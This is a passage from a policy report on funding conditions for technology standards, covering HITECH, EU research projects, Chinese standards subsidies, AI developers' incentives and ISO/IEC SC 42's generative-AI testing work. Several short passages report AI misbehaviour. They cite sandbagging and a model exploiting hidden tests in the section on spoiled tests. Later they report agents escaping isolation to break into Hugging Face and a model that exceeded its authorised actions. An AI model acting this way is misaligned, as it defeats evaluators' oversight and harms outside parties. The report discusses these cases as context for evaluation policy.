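The programme was also expensive. An increase of 7.8 percentage points a year over the five years after payments began amounts to 39% of eligible hospitals, or about 1,660. At a total of $21 billion, that is roughly $12.6 million for each additional hospital. The average payment per eligible hospital was only about $5 million, and the figures differ because the government also paid hospitals that already had electronic records or would have bought them anyway. In *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*, Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues (2013) had worried that the money could easily reward the hospitals that needed it least, since large teaching hospitals were far more likely than small or rural ones to have electronic records before the Act. Asked whether the programme was good value, Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress (*Program that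 paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017) that it might not feel like money well spent yet, but would in a decade.

The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* suggests that the Act could be a model for spreading other valuable technologies, but the record on data exchange calls for more caution. The study measured whether hospitals had electronic record systems, and a hospital can have one and still send patients' records by fax. Adler-Milstein and her colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that electronic records are worth much more when hospitals' systems connect with each other. Exchange lagged so far behind adoption that in 2016 Congress passed a separate law against "information blocking", in which software companies or hospitals obstruct the sharing of records.

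Incentives explain much of this. A hospital benefits from its own electronic records even if no other hospital has them. If it shares those records freely, its patients can more easily go to a competitor, and the hospital becomes less dependent on its software company. The government's payments were enough to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, which were useful to them, but getting hospitals to share records required more pressure than the payments supplied.

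### European research projects and the selection problem

HITECH paid people to use software that companies already sold. Figures on whether funded projects help write new standards come mainly from the EU. *Scoping study for supporting the development of a code of practice* (Radauer, Baronowski and colleagues, 2022) analysed a European Commission survey of projects in Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe. The Commission contacted 2,200 projects that had shown some evidence of standards work, and 1,020 replied. It asked whether the project had led to a specific proposal for a new or revised standard, or had aimed to support one already under way. The answers were 25% yes, 58% no and 17% don't know.

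The 25% figure is generous because it counts attempts to contribute to a standard, whether or not one was published. It also covers only projects with some sign of standards work. If none of the projects that didn't respond to the survey contributed, the share falls to about 12% of the 2,200. The figure may also miss some contributions, because some projects were still running and respondents may not have known about their colleagues' informal work.

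Radauer and colleagues found several reasons why so few projects contributed to standards. A standard needs consensus among many organisations, which usually takes longer than a project lasts, so a single project can rarely produce a full standard. Researchers often know little about how standards bodies work, and universities rarely count standards work towards promotion. Start-ups may rely on trade secrets that they would have to publish in a standard. About 70% of the projects had no standards body involved, and where one was involved, it seldom affected the project's technical choices.

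Some applicants probably never intended to do much standards work. The study warns of "standards-washing", in which applicants promise such work to make a proposal look better. It advises projects to give standards a separate task with its own budget, a person in charge and a definite output. Nearly 40% of the surveyed projects had such a task, and about 10% more had a whole work package. A funder that required this could see when a project neglected its standards work, though the requirement would not shorten a committee's work.

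Instead of a full standard, researchers can write a lighter document, such as a workshop agreement from the European standards body CEN. A workshop agreement doesn't need full consensus and can be finished before a project's funding ends, but it carries less authority. The EU has also paid for services that help researchers with standards. *Piloting standardisation support services for research projects* (2024) describes HSbooster.eu, a pilot that advises projects on standards work, and CORDIS's *Boosting the Exploitation of Standardisation Inputs from European Projects* covers STAND4EU, which tried to bring researchers and standards bodies closer together.

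Even a figure much higher than 25% would not show that a funding condition works, because the projects that promise standards may be the ones that would have produced them anyway (the selection problem). Suppose that 40 of 100 projects that promise standards work deliver a proposal, compared with 10 of 100 similar-looking projects that promise nothing. The difference is 30 proposals. If 30 of the projects that made the promise would have delivered without it, the promise produced only 10 of those proposals. The other 20 are due to projects that were already more likely to deliver being more likely to make the promise.

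European research funders may favor applicants who already take part in standards work. *Proposal success in Horizon 2020* found that experienced, reputable consortia with more applied projects were more likely to win funding. Such consortia are also more likely to include companies that already have people on standards committees. Radauer and colleagues recommend recruiting partners with that experience. This is good advice if the goal is a finished standards document, but it makes the effect of a funding condition harder to measure, because the funder is then choosing the applicants who need the condition least.

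Adler-Milstein and Jha largely avoided the problem because the law determined which hospitals were eligible, regardless of their interest in electronic records. A research funder could do something similar by choosing its projects first and then attaching the standards duty to a random half of them. This would cost almost nothing extra, and after a few years, comparing the two halves would show what the duty had achieved.

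### Chinese payments per standard

Selection is a bigger worry with China's local payments because many schemes pay only after a standard appears, so a company that would have written the standard anyway collects the same money as one that the payment persuaded. SESEC lists payments in Heilongjiang to private and "time-honoured" companies that play a leading role in a standard: 500,000 yuan for an international one, 200,000 for a national one, 100,000 for an industry-sector one and 50,000 for a local one. Ten local standards therefore earn a company as much as one international standard, and may well take less work.

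These lists give the amounts but not the results, so the evidence for or against the payments is mostly indirect. A rise in the number of Chinese proposals would not show whether the payments worked, because Chinese technology companies grew enormously in the same period. Gong and Zhang's *Standardization in China* describes major Chinese contributions to international standards in telecommunications, high-speed rail and solar energy. In all three industries, Chinese companies had large markets, their own technology and a strong commercial interest in the outcome. The local payments are probably too small to have influenced a large telecoms manufacturer, though they might help a small company that could not otherwise afford the travel.

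Paying per standard risks rewarding quantity over quality, but research on a related Chinese policy is mildly encouraging. *Could government lead the way?* (2021) concluded that subsidies covering part of the expense of getting a patent had helped to improve patent quality, though the effect faded over time and depended more on experienced innovators than on newcomers. Partial funding may have helped because a company that pays some of the cost itself has less reason to file weak applications. If the same holds for standards, Beijing's rule of paying no more than actual expenses is a better design than Heilongjiang's fixed prices. The comparison is limited, however, because a patent has to get past an examiner, while an industry group can publish its own standard.

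Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the local schemes, which differ in size and began and ended at different times. For example, Shenzhen's rules offering up to 100,000 yuan for standards from industry associations took effect in October 2019 and were valid for five years, according to SESEC. If the city didn't renew them, researchers could check whether its associations afterwards published fewer standards than associations in cities that kept paying. They could also check whether companies use those standards, which would take longer but be more informative.

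### What separates success from failure

NSFNET and HITECH spread technology that already worked. TCP/IP was running on a growing network when NSF chose it, and hospitals could buy health-record software before the government paid them to. GOSIP, by contrast, directed agencies to buy products that were still scarce and incomplete. A funder can check for this problem in advance by asking whether a willing recipient could comply on the day it signs the agreement.

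Users also need to gain something from the standard itself. HITECH offers the clearest comparison, because the same government offered the same hospitals money for software that was supposed to both keep electronic records and share them. Hospitals adopted the records, which helped them, but were much slower to share them. In networking, each campus that joined NSFNET made TCP/IP more useful to the others. OSI would have offered the same benefit if enough people had used it, but an agency that switched early would have paid the full cost and gained little.

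NSF also had leverage because it controlled something campuses wanted, a fast and free connection to supercomputers and to each other. It never had to threaten clawback, because campuses that didn't comply went without the connection. HITECH's payments gave the government similar leverage over hospitals, but were much more expensive. GOSIP relied on the government's size as a customer, which was not enough, because manufacturers could sell OSI to agencies to satisfy the rule while selling TCP/IP to those agencies and everyone else. A European research funder is in an even weaker position because it controls only the grant.

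What triggers the reward also matters. Hospitals had to show that they used the software, whereas agencies under GOSIP only had to buy compliant products, and companies in Heilongjiang only have to get a standard finished. Each rule gave people good reason to do what it rewarded and little reason to do more.

These explanations are easier to give in hindsight. In 1986, ISO backed OSI and 19 government organisations were preparing to buy it, so a cautious official might well have judged it the safer choice. TCP/IP's advantage was that people were already using it. Existing use counts for more than official backing, but it is easy to overlook when comparing documents.

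The clear successes also involved the adoption of existing technology. Evidence that conditions produce new standards is much weaker, and the European survey suggests that most projects contribute nothing to standards, even among those that showed some interest. AI funding with such a condition would mostly pay for drafting new standards. A government could improve its chances of success by starting from a test method that several evaluators already use, even one without official status yet.

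## Why AI developers' incentives differ from those of ordinary manufacturers

The funding conditions that worked, on NSFNET and hospital records, required people to use something that already helped them. A government that makes AI funding conditional on following a standard therefore needs to know whether frontier developers have their own reasons to want that standard, as ordinary manufacturers often do.

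### What a manufacturer gains from a standard

A company that makes electrical plugs wants them to fit other companies' sockets. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled markets of this kind. A buyer in their model will pay up to

r + v(y)

where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own, and v(y) is the extra value of a network that the buyer expects to have y users. If two firms' products don't work together, y counts only one firm's customers. If they do, y counts everyone's.

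When a small firm makes its product compatible with a large firm's, it can offer its customers a much bigger network. The large firm's network hardly grows, and the firm loses an advantage over its rival. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while small firms tend to favour it. In their model, firms as a group also want less compatibility than would be best for society, so even makers of ordinary products such as plugs don't always want a standard.

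Firms that want a common standard may still wait for each other to adopt it. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when firms have incomplete information, but not when they all have the same preferences and complete information. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) finds that early adopters also bear a disproportionate share of the costs while old and new products don't yet work together.

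Standards can also make testing cheaper and open foreign markets. IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, runs a scheme it calls "one test, one certificate". A kettle maker can have a laboratory test its product against an IEC standard, and certification bodies in other member countries will recognise the result, after allowing for declared national differences. Following a standard also helps a manufacturer defend itself in court, though it may not win the case. If a toy injures a child, for example, the maker can show that it followed recognised practice.

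Companies that sit on standards committees describe their motives somewhat differently. *Motives to standardize* (Blind and Mangelsdorf, 2016) uses a 2008 survey in which 268 German electrical and machinery firms rated twelve motives from −2 (low importance) to +2 (high). Firms rated making regulations friendly to industry highest, at 1.18, followed by getting their own content into standards, at 0.82. Opening new markets scored 0.54 and compatibility with complementary products 0.49. The survey is old and leaves out firms that never joined a committee, but it suggests that many members join mainly to influence what regulators will require of them. AI developers have that motive too, but the other motives apply to them much less.

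### The same motives at a frontier developer

A standard for safety evaluations doesn't make a model compatible with other products. A customer's accounting software works equally well with the model however many times METR ran each test. Comparable results mostly benefit evaluators, regulators and the public, who don't pay the developer for them.

A developer that people already trust may have less to gain from a common test, because the test would let a less trusted rival show that its model is just as safe. This reasoning is by analogy with Katz and Shapiro's finding about reputation.

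Market access is also a weak motive for now. A developer can sell to most of the world over the internet without a laboratory certificate, although new laws are starting to change this. A common test would save little money because few authorities require tests that it could replace. Developers mostly choose their own tests, so a standard would probably add to their work.

Liability gives AI developers reasons both for and against safety testing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause. Following a recognised standard might help the company defend itself. But if a developer finds a dangerous ability during testing and releases the model anyway, the people suing it can use the test report as evidence.

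Precise promises carry a similar risk. A California law, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A company can therefore reduce its risk of fines by promising less. The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development.

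The scores are low partly because the criteria come from mature industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some vagueness is reasonable when the science is uncertain. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the industry's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores. The California fine gives companies a reason to stay vague, but it can't fully explain the scores either, because companies began publishing frameworks before the law existed.

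### Harm to outsiders

A faulty plug usually shocks the buyer or someone in the buyer's home, whereas the worst harms from a frontier model could fall on people who never used it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) complains that the prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. This complaint is partly about prospectuses in general, since their purpose is to warn investors.

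Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Anthropic hopes to go public at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If one of its models contributed to a disaster that cost the world $10 trillion, shareholders would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so they would be willing to spend far less on preventing it than the public would want.

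Customers can't fill the gap because they can't see most of what matters for safety. A business can find out within a week whether a model writes good code, but it has no easy way to learn whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and little commercial reason to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

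Car buyers once had a similar problem. Cars had to pass basic legal crash tests, but nobody published the results. In February 1997, Euro NCAP, an independent crash-testing programme, published its first results (Global NCAP, *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, 2017). Of the seven small cars in the first round, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four for protecting adult occupants, and the popular Rover 100 got one.

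Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests and claimed that no car could get four stars, but a Volvo did five months later. In What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, Matthew Avery, who has worked with the programme since it began, recalls that carmakers started competing for five stars after the Renault Laguna earned them in 2001. By 2017, nine out of ten cars sold in Europe had a rating.

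The same programme also tested how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, and there the manufacturers were slow to improve. The European Commission, in an older review of the ratings, noted that only one car had ever earned four stars for pedestrian protection and that fewer than 7% had earned three. It expected improvement only once new legislation came into force. These were the same companies and the same testers, so the most likely explanation is that buyers care more about their own safety than about that of people in the road. (Pedestrian protection may also be harder to engineer, which would explain part of the gap.)

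Competition over AI safety scores could work roughly where the harm falls on the customer. A customer whose files could be deleted by an AI agent is like the driver, and might well pay for a system with a better score, while the victim of a biological attack is like the pedestrian. Euro NCAP's stars now cover both occupants and pedestrians, so a manufacturer that wants the top rating has to protect both. An AI standard could likewise combine harm to customers and harm to outsiders in one headline score, though agreeing on the weights would be hard.

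### Access, secrets and spoiled tests

Euro NCAP also had an advantage over AI evaluators because cars are easy to buy. Its *Car safety testing* explains that the programme can get cars anonymously from dealerships and tests them at independent laboratories. An AI evaluator can buy access to a public model, but only after its release and with the safeguards switched on. METR needed OpenAI to supply a special version to test what a model could do without safeguards.

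AI developers have a lot of control over outside evaluations of their models. Brundage and colleagues describe how companies grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with Astra. Unlike a carmaker facing crash tests, a developer can often shorten or refuse an evaluation it dislikes.

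A developer may have honest reasons to refuse an evaluator deep access. Such access could reveal how the company trained the model or gets good performance from it, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should stay confidential. The details are valuable because developers' leads are short. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. A leaked technique that saved a rival three weeks would remove about a sixth of that lead.

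Firms can also reveal knowledge to competitors in standards committees. In the German survey, smaller firms put more weight than larger ones on learning from other companies in committees. The leading firm in a field presumably has the most to teach and the least to learn, so it has the weakest reason to send its best engineer.

Companies in other industries already let financial auditors examine their accounts and hired hackers test their networks, under strict terms that protect their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises. The need to protect secrets therefore makes evaluation standards harder to implement, but probably not unworkable.

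Publishing an AI test can also make it less reliable. Carmakers can read Euro NCAP's protocols and design their cars to pass, and those cars then protect people in that kind of crash. But a model trained on a test's questions may learn the answers without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure. If the test is of safeguards, the model may learn to refuse the exact requests in it and still answer similar ones.

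A standard can avoid this problem by publishing the method and keeping the tasks secret. But someone then has to keep writing new tasks, and a developer that paid for them would be funding a test it must not prepare for. The tasks would also need replacing often. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years, whereas Anthropic earned more than 80% of last quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. At that pace, developers would release several generations of models within one Euro NCAP cycle.

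Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a car can't detect a crash test and crumple more safely. Stelling and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which an AI system hides a dangerous ability, among the problems that set AI apart from older industries, though they present it as a possibility and don't measure it. METR did find GPT-5.6 Sol using its submissions to learn about hidden tests, which shows that a model can exploit the test itself.

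The developer is best placed to look for this behaviour, since it can read the model's hidden reasoning and examine its internals. But it also benefits when its model does well on a test, whatever the reason, so outsiders have to rely on the developer to investigate its own good results.

### What a delay costs

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

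A developer with annualized revenue of $65 billion would be close to Anthropic's size. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, and Yeni Şafak reports growth of 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. These figures imply revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion a year.

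Suppose that 5% of the developer's revenue depends on its next release, and that a new evaluation standard delays the release by two weeks. The delay defers

$65 billion × 0.05 × 2/52 = $125 million

A $10 million grant is 8% of that, and would cover a little over one day of delay.

If customers simply wait, the developer collects most of the deferred revenue later, and the grant might be enough. But if a rival's next model will end the sales period on a fixed date, the developer permanently loses two weeks of sales. The grant covers the loss only if less than 8% of the deferred revenue is permanently lost. The assumption that 5% of revenue depends on the release is also a guess. If the share were 20%, the delay would defer $500 million.

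Profit matters more to the company than revenue, but a delay wouldn't reduce its costs much. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, and it warns investors that it will owe its computing bills regardless of business conditions.

A race between developers could make the delay even more damaging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If each model helps to build the next, a two-week delay now may lead to a longer one later.

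The $10 million grant looks small only when compared with standards that can delay a release. It would do a lot to support shared definitions and reporting forms.

### Two games

The cost of a standard also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a strict evaluation standard. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first in each pair.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
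|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A does not adopt | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both developers adopt, the public trusts the industry more and neither falls behind, so each gets 3. If only A adopts, A is delayed while B takes A's customers and shares in the public's trust, so B gets 4 and A gets 0.

A does better by not adopting, whether B adopts (4 rather than 3) or not (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so neither adopts and each gets 1, although they would both prefer the 3 that each gets when both adopt.

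Now suppose that a government pays s to every developer that adopts. If B adopts, A gets 3 + s by adopting and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets s by adopting and 1 by refusing. Adopting is better in both cases if s is greater than 1, so any payment above 1 makes adoption the dominant choice for both firms. (This assumes that a firm which takes the money keeps its promise, which is the problem of compliance from the design of funding conditions.)

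Paying only one firm doesn't get both to adopt. If A alone receives 1.5, it adopts and ends up with 1.5. B still gets 4 by staying out and only 3 by adopting, so it stays out. The payment leaves A better off by 0.5 and B by 3, so it mainly benefits the firm that refused. Something like this would happen if a country funded its own developer and the main competitor was abroad.

If one point in this game were worth the $125 million from the earlier example, the government would have to pay each firm more than $125 million. A $10 million grant would be worth 0.08 of a point. The government would also have to pay again at every release, because the firms would face the same temptation each time.

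Plug manufacturers face different incentives. As before, two firms get 3 each if both adopt a common plug and 1 each if neither does, and a firm that adopts alone gets 0. But a firm that keeps its old design while its rival adopts the common plug now gets 1, because it gains nothing from the rival's switch. Each firm therefore wants to do what the other does. If each expects the other to adopt, both will adopt without being paid to.

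The plug-makers can still get stuck with a payoff of 1 each, for the reasons that Farrell and Saloner studied, but paying one firm is enough to prevent this. If A receives more than 1 for adopting, it will adopt, and B will follow because it then gets 3 by adopting and 1 by staying out. The government might not have to spend anything, because it could promise to compensate A only if B failed to follow, and B would follow. That promise would fail in the developers' game, because each firm has the strongest incentive to stay out when it is sure that the other will adopt.

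The two-firm game is simplified and probably too pessimistic. There are only a few frontier developers, and they release models every few months, so one that abandons a shared standard can expect the others to abandon it next time. That threat can sustain cooperation if the companies can tell who is keeping to the standard, which is currently difficult. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, so weak testing at one company can lead another to accept more risk.

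As Mowshowitz reads its position, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does, which fits the game quite well.

### Why developers might want standards anyway

Anything that rewards a developer for adopting alone has the same effect as the payment s. If customers, insurers or the fear of accidents added more than 1 to the payoff from adopting, developers would adopt without public money.

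Such a reward is most likely to come from business customers. They carry some of the risk when an agent breaks into a system its user never meant it to touch, which Anthropic's prospectus warns can happen. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results.

How much customers will pay for safety is less clear. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, downloadable models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak. This suggests many customers readily switch for a lower price. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so customers with more at stake may be less willing to switch.

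Insurers could push developers harder than customers do, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer that covered a developer for harm to third parties would want to know how dangerous its models are, and might charge less for one that passed a recognised test. The developer would also bear some of the cost of that harm. So far this is mostly a hope. Insurers have no reason to measure AI risks that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about such exclusions, and to require explicit AI coverage from developers that sell to the state.

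Differing laws give AI developers a motive closer to that of ordinary manufacturers, because a company that faces a different test in every jurisdiction would save money if they all accepted the same one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, from September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements with common testing rules, and for compatible standards abroad. He names frontier-safety measures in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts that OpenAI has supported, and wants the states' rules to converge.

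Lehane's proposal is also what the game predicts. A developer that would lose by adopting a standard alone can sincerely want a law that makes everyone adopt it. He argues that people won't use AI widely unless they trust it, so strong safeguards help the business. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI wants to help write its own rules, much as the German manufacturers did. The two motives are compatible, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart until the debate turned to details such as which harness to use.

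The best evidence that poor safety costs developers money comes from the incidents of 2026. In July, according to METR's later investigation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

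OpenAI hasn't said how much it lost through these decisions, and a pause in training doesn't always delay a release. But the decisions are a reason to compare the two-week delay with the losses an evaluation could prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a shared evaluation takes two weeks and that pulling a model at the last moment sets a developer back thirteen. The evaluation would save time on average if it lowered the chance of that setback by more than 2/13, or about 15 percentage points. A developer that had just shelved a flagship model might consider the evaluation worthwhile on those terms.

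These costs give a company a strong reason to test its models but a weaker one to share a standard. OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests, which required no agreement with Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A company will want a common standard only if it also cares what happens at other companies. It has some reason to care, since an accident at one developer can lead to investigations and new laws that affect all of them.

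Developers might want a standard for isolating models during safety tests even if their rivals ignored it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped during such a test, so the test itself caused the harm. Isolation rules would protect outsiders and save the developer from another pause. They reveal little about how a model works and remain useful even if a model trains on them. A developer would probably adopt them for its own benefit, and a modest grant could pay engineers to write them.

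## How formal standards bodies produce an AI testing standard

A grant could pay engineers to write rules for isolating models during tests, but their draft becomes a formal standard only if a standards body adopts it. The obvious place to send it is SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. SC 42 is already working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document about testing generative AI, and that document's progress gives a fair idea of what the engineers' draft would go through.

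### The committee and its stages

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body, such as BSI for the UK or DIN for Germany. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 voting members, 26 observers, more than 800 experts and 61 active projects. ISO lists ANSI, an American institute, as SC 42's secretariat.

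The rules for its work are in the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO/IEC (2026) issued a new edition this year, the first to apply one set of procedures to both organisations, and it took effect on 5 October. A full international standard goes through these stages (the voting thresholds are those of the previous edition):

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of the voting members that vote, and at least five that promise experts |
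| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | The group's agreement |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft | Consensus, or two-thirds if that is in doubt |
| Enquiry | All ISO and IEC members can vote | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Countries vote yes or no on the final text | The same as for enquiry |
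| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | No vote |

Abstentions don't count towards these totals.

ISO/IEC 42119-8 has a shorter route to publication because it is a Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document that ISO and IEC publish when a subject is too new for a full standard. It skips the enquiry vote and needs only a two-thirds majority in one final ballot.

### Singapore's proposal

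Singapore put the document forward. Its media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, had already built testing tools for domestic companies. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) lists the AI Verify Toolkit, a separate starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and a "sandbox" for the new AI assurance industry. A government that has written test guidance for its own companies already has most of a first draft of a standard, and it benefits if other countries adopt something similar.

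Countries finished voting on the proposal on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a project page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* dates the start of the project to 12 September. SC 42 gave the project to a working group it shares with ISO and IEC's software engineering committee.

In April 2026, SC 42 held its plenary meeting in Singapore, with more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. The press covered the document as a new idea, as in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026), although countries had voted on it ten months earlier. In June, a year after the vote, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. ISO noted that a working group had prepared a draft, but the document had not reached the committee stage.

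The last steps also take months. ISO/IEC (2025) opened the final vote on Part 2 of the same series, also a Technical Specification, on 9 June 2025 and closed it on 4 August. Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) gives 2 November as the publication date, 21 weeks after the vote opened. Nobody was supposed to change the substance during that time.

Since October, a project that does not reach approval within 36 months faces automatic cancellation (ISO, 2026). Full standards can get one extension of up to a year, but specifications can't. If the 36 months for ISO/IEC 42119-8 began in September 2025, the working group has until September 2028 to reach approval.

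### What the document covers

BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* reproduces the proposal so that people in the UK can comment on it. The proposal gives two reasons for a standard: testers assess generative AI inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare or reproduce, and companies, including model developers, have asked for one.

The document would cover two methods. In benchmarking, the tester gives the system a test with scoring criteria fixed in advance. In red teaming, people or other models invent prompts to make the system misbehave. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, so it leaves out techniques such as data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. The document would also explain each method's strengths and limits, how to interpret results, and what to record.

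It will not set numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. This matters more than it may seem. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a tester picks prompts at random. The chance of finding the fault with n prompts is

1 − 0.999^n

A tester who tries 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of finding a failure, and one who tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Both could follow the specification, and the one who tried 100 would probably report no failures. The guidance on documentation could solve much of this problem, because readers who know that the tester tried only 100 prompts can give the result less weight.

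The proposal mostly covers the risks of ordinary chatbots: false statements, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It also mentions "potential for misuse", but includes no test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. A tester could use its red-teaming guidance to attack a model's safeguards, as Gray Swan does with requests about chemical weapons. METR's time horizons fit the proposal poorly because it covers systems that take in text and return text, while METR's tests give the model a harness and hours of work on a computer.

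The other parts of the series are more general still. Part 2 applies ISO and IEC's existing software-testing standards to AI, with testers choosing their methods according to the risks. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. Under both parts, testers look for a dangerous ability only if they have already listed it as a risk. iTeh's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* lists red teaming as the subject of Part 7.

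The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. A frontier developer that took its risk assessment seriously would include biological weapons, but 42001 contains no test for them. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. Most international AI standards have few users, but the interviewees saw 42001 as an exception because companies had begun to use it. Anthropic is one of the paper's examples.

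SC 42 also has a document on the risks of generative AI, which the Chinese government presents as its own achievement. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported in November that China had led the "world's first" proposal for an international standard on generative AI governance, covering problems such as deepfakes and model poisoning. The proposal's title matches that of ISO/IEC 25568, a guidance document that was in ISO's approval phase in June. It is therefore well ahead of Singapore's, perhaps because guidance on managing risk is easier to agree on than test methods.

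### What consensus does to a text

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any important group. This doesn't require unanimity, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 usually reaches it. The 34 resolutions in its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) passed unanimously unless the text notes otherwise.

The easiest way to resolve an objection is often to make the text less specific. If one country wants red teams to try at least 100 prompts, another wants 1,000 and a third wants 10,000, all three can accept "a sufficient number of prompts" without changing what they do. Singapore's proposal avoided this argument by ruling out such numbers before drafting began.

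Some disagreements are about values. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness in language models as their case study, and one interviewee raised the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The interviewee said that a company following a standard based on this rule would break UK equality law. Committees respond to this sort of conflict by keeping to technical questions. For example, an existing ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

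Dangerous capabilities should be easier in this respect, since an exploit either works or doesn't, whatever a country's equality laws. But formal standards are public, and dozens of countries help write them. A precise test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent would show readers which steps are hard, and governments that distrust each other are unlikely to draft one together. A formal standard would therefore probably have to describe how to run the test without including the questions.

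Vague wording does have a use, because a specific figure such as 1,000 might be far too low by 2030. "A sufficient number" will still make sense then, and a tester can tighten it later.

### Who pays for the experts

ISO and IEC don't pay the people who write their standards. An employer normally covers the expert's salary and travel, so the experts who take part tend to work for organizations that gain from their involvement. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid Big Tech staff who spend "80 hours a week" on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Eighty is presumably an exaggeration, but even five hours a week adds up to 780 hours over a 36-month project. That is nearly 20 weeks of full-time work, which is a lot of staff time for a small charity to contribute.

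Another interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is over half of a 36-month project. Japan's separate grant for standards work in its Beyond 5G fund covers two years. A company that used it to send a beginner might get less than six useful months, so a funder would do better to pay for someone who already knows the committee, or to fund a longer period.

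Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, regardless of the size of its delegation. A bigger delegation still has more influence over the draft, because working groups write the text and a country with six experts can write more of it than a country with one. Large companies can also affect several votes by placing staff in several national committees. China's market regulator said that the country has nearly 400 experts registered with the relevant ISO bodies and leads 29 basic AI standards, Jiemian News (2026) reported.

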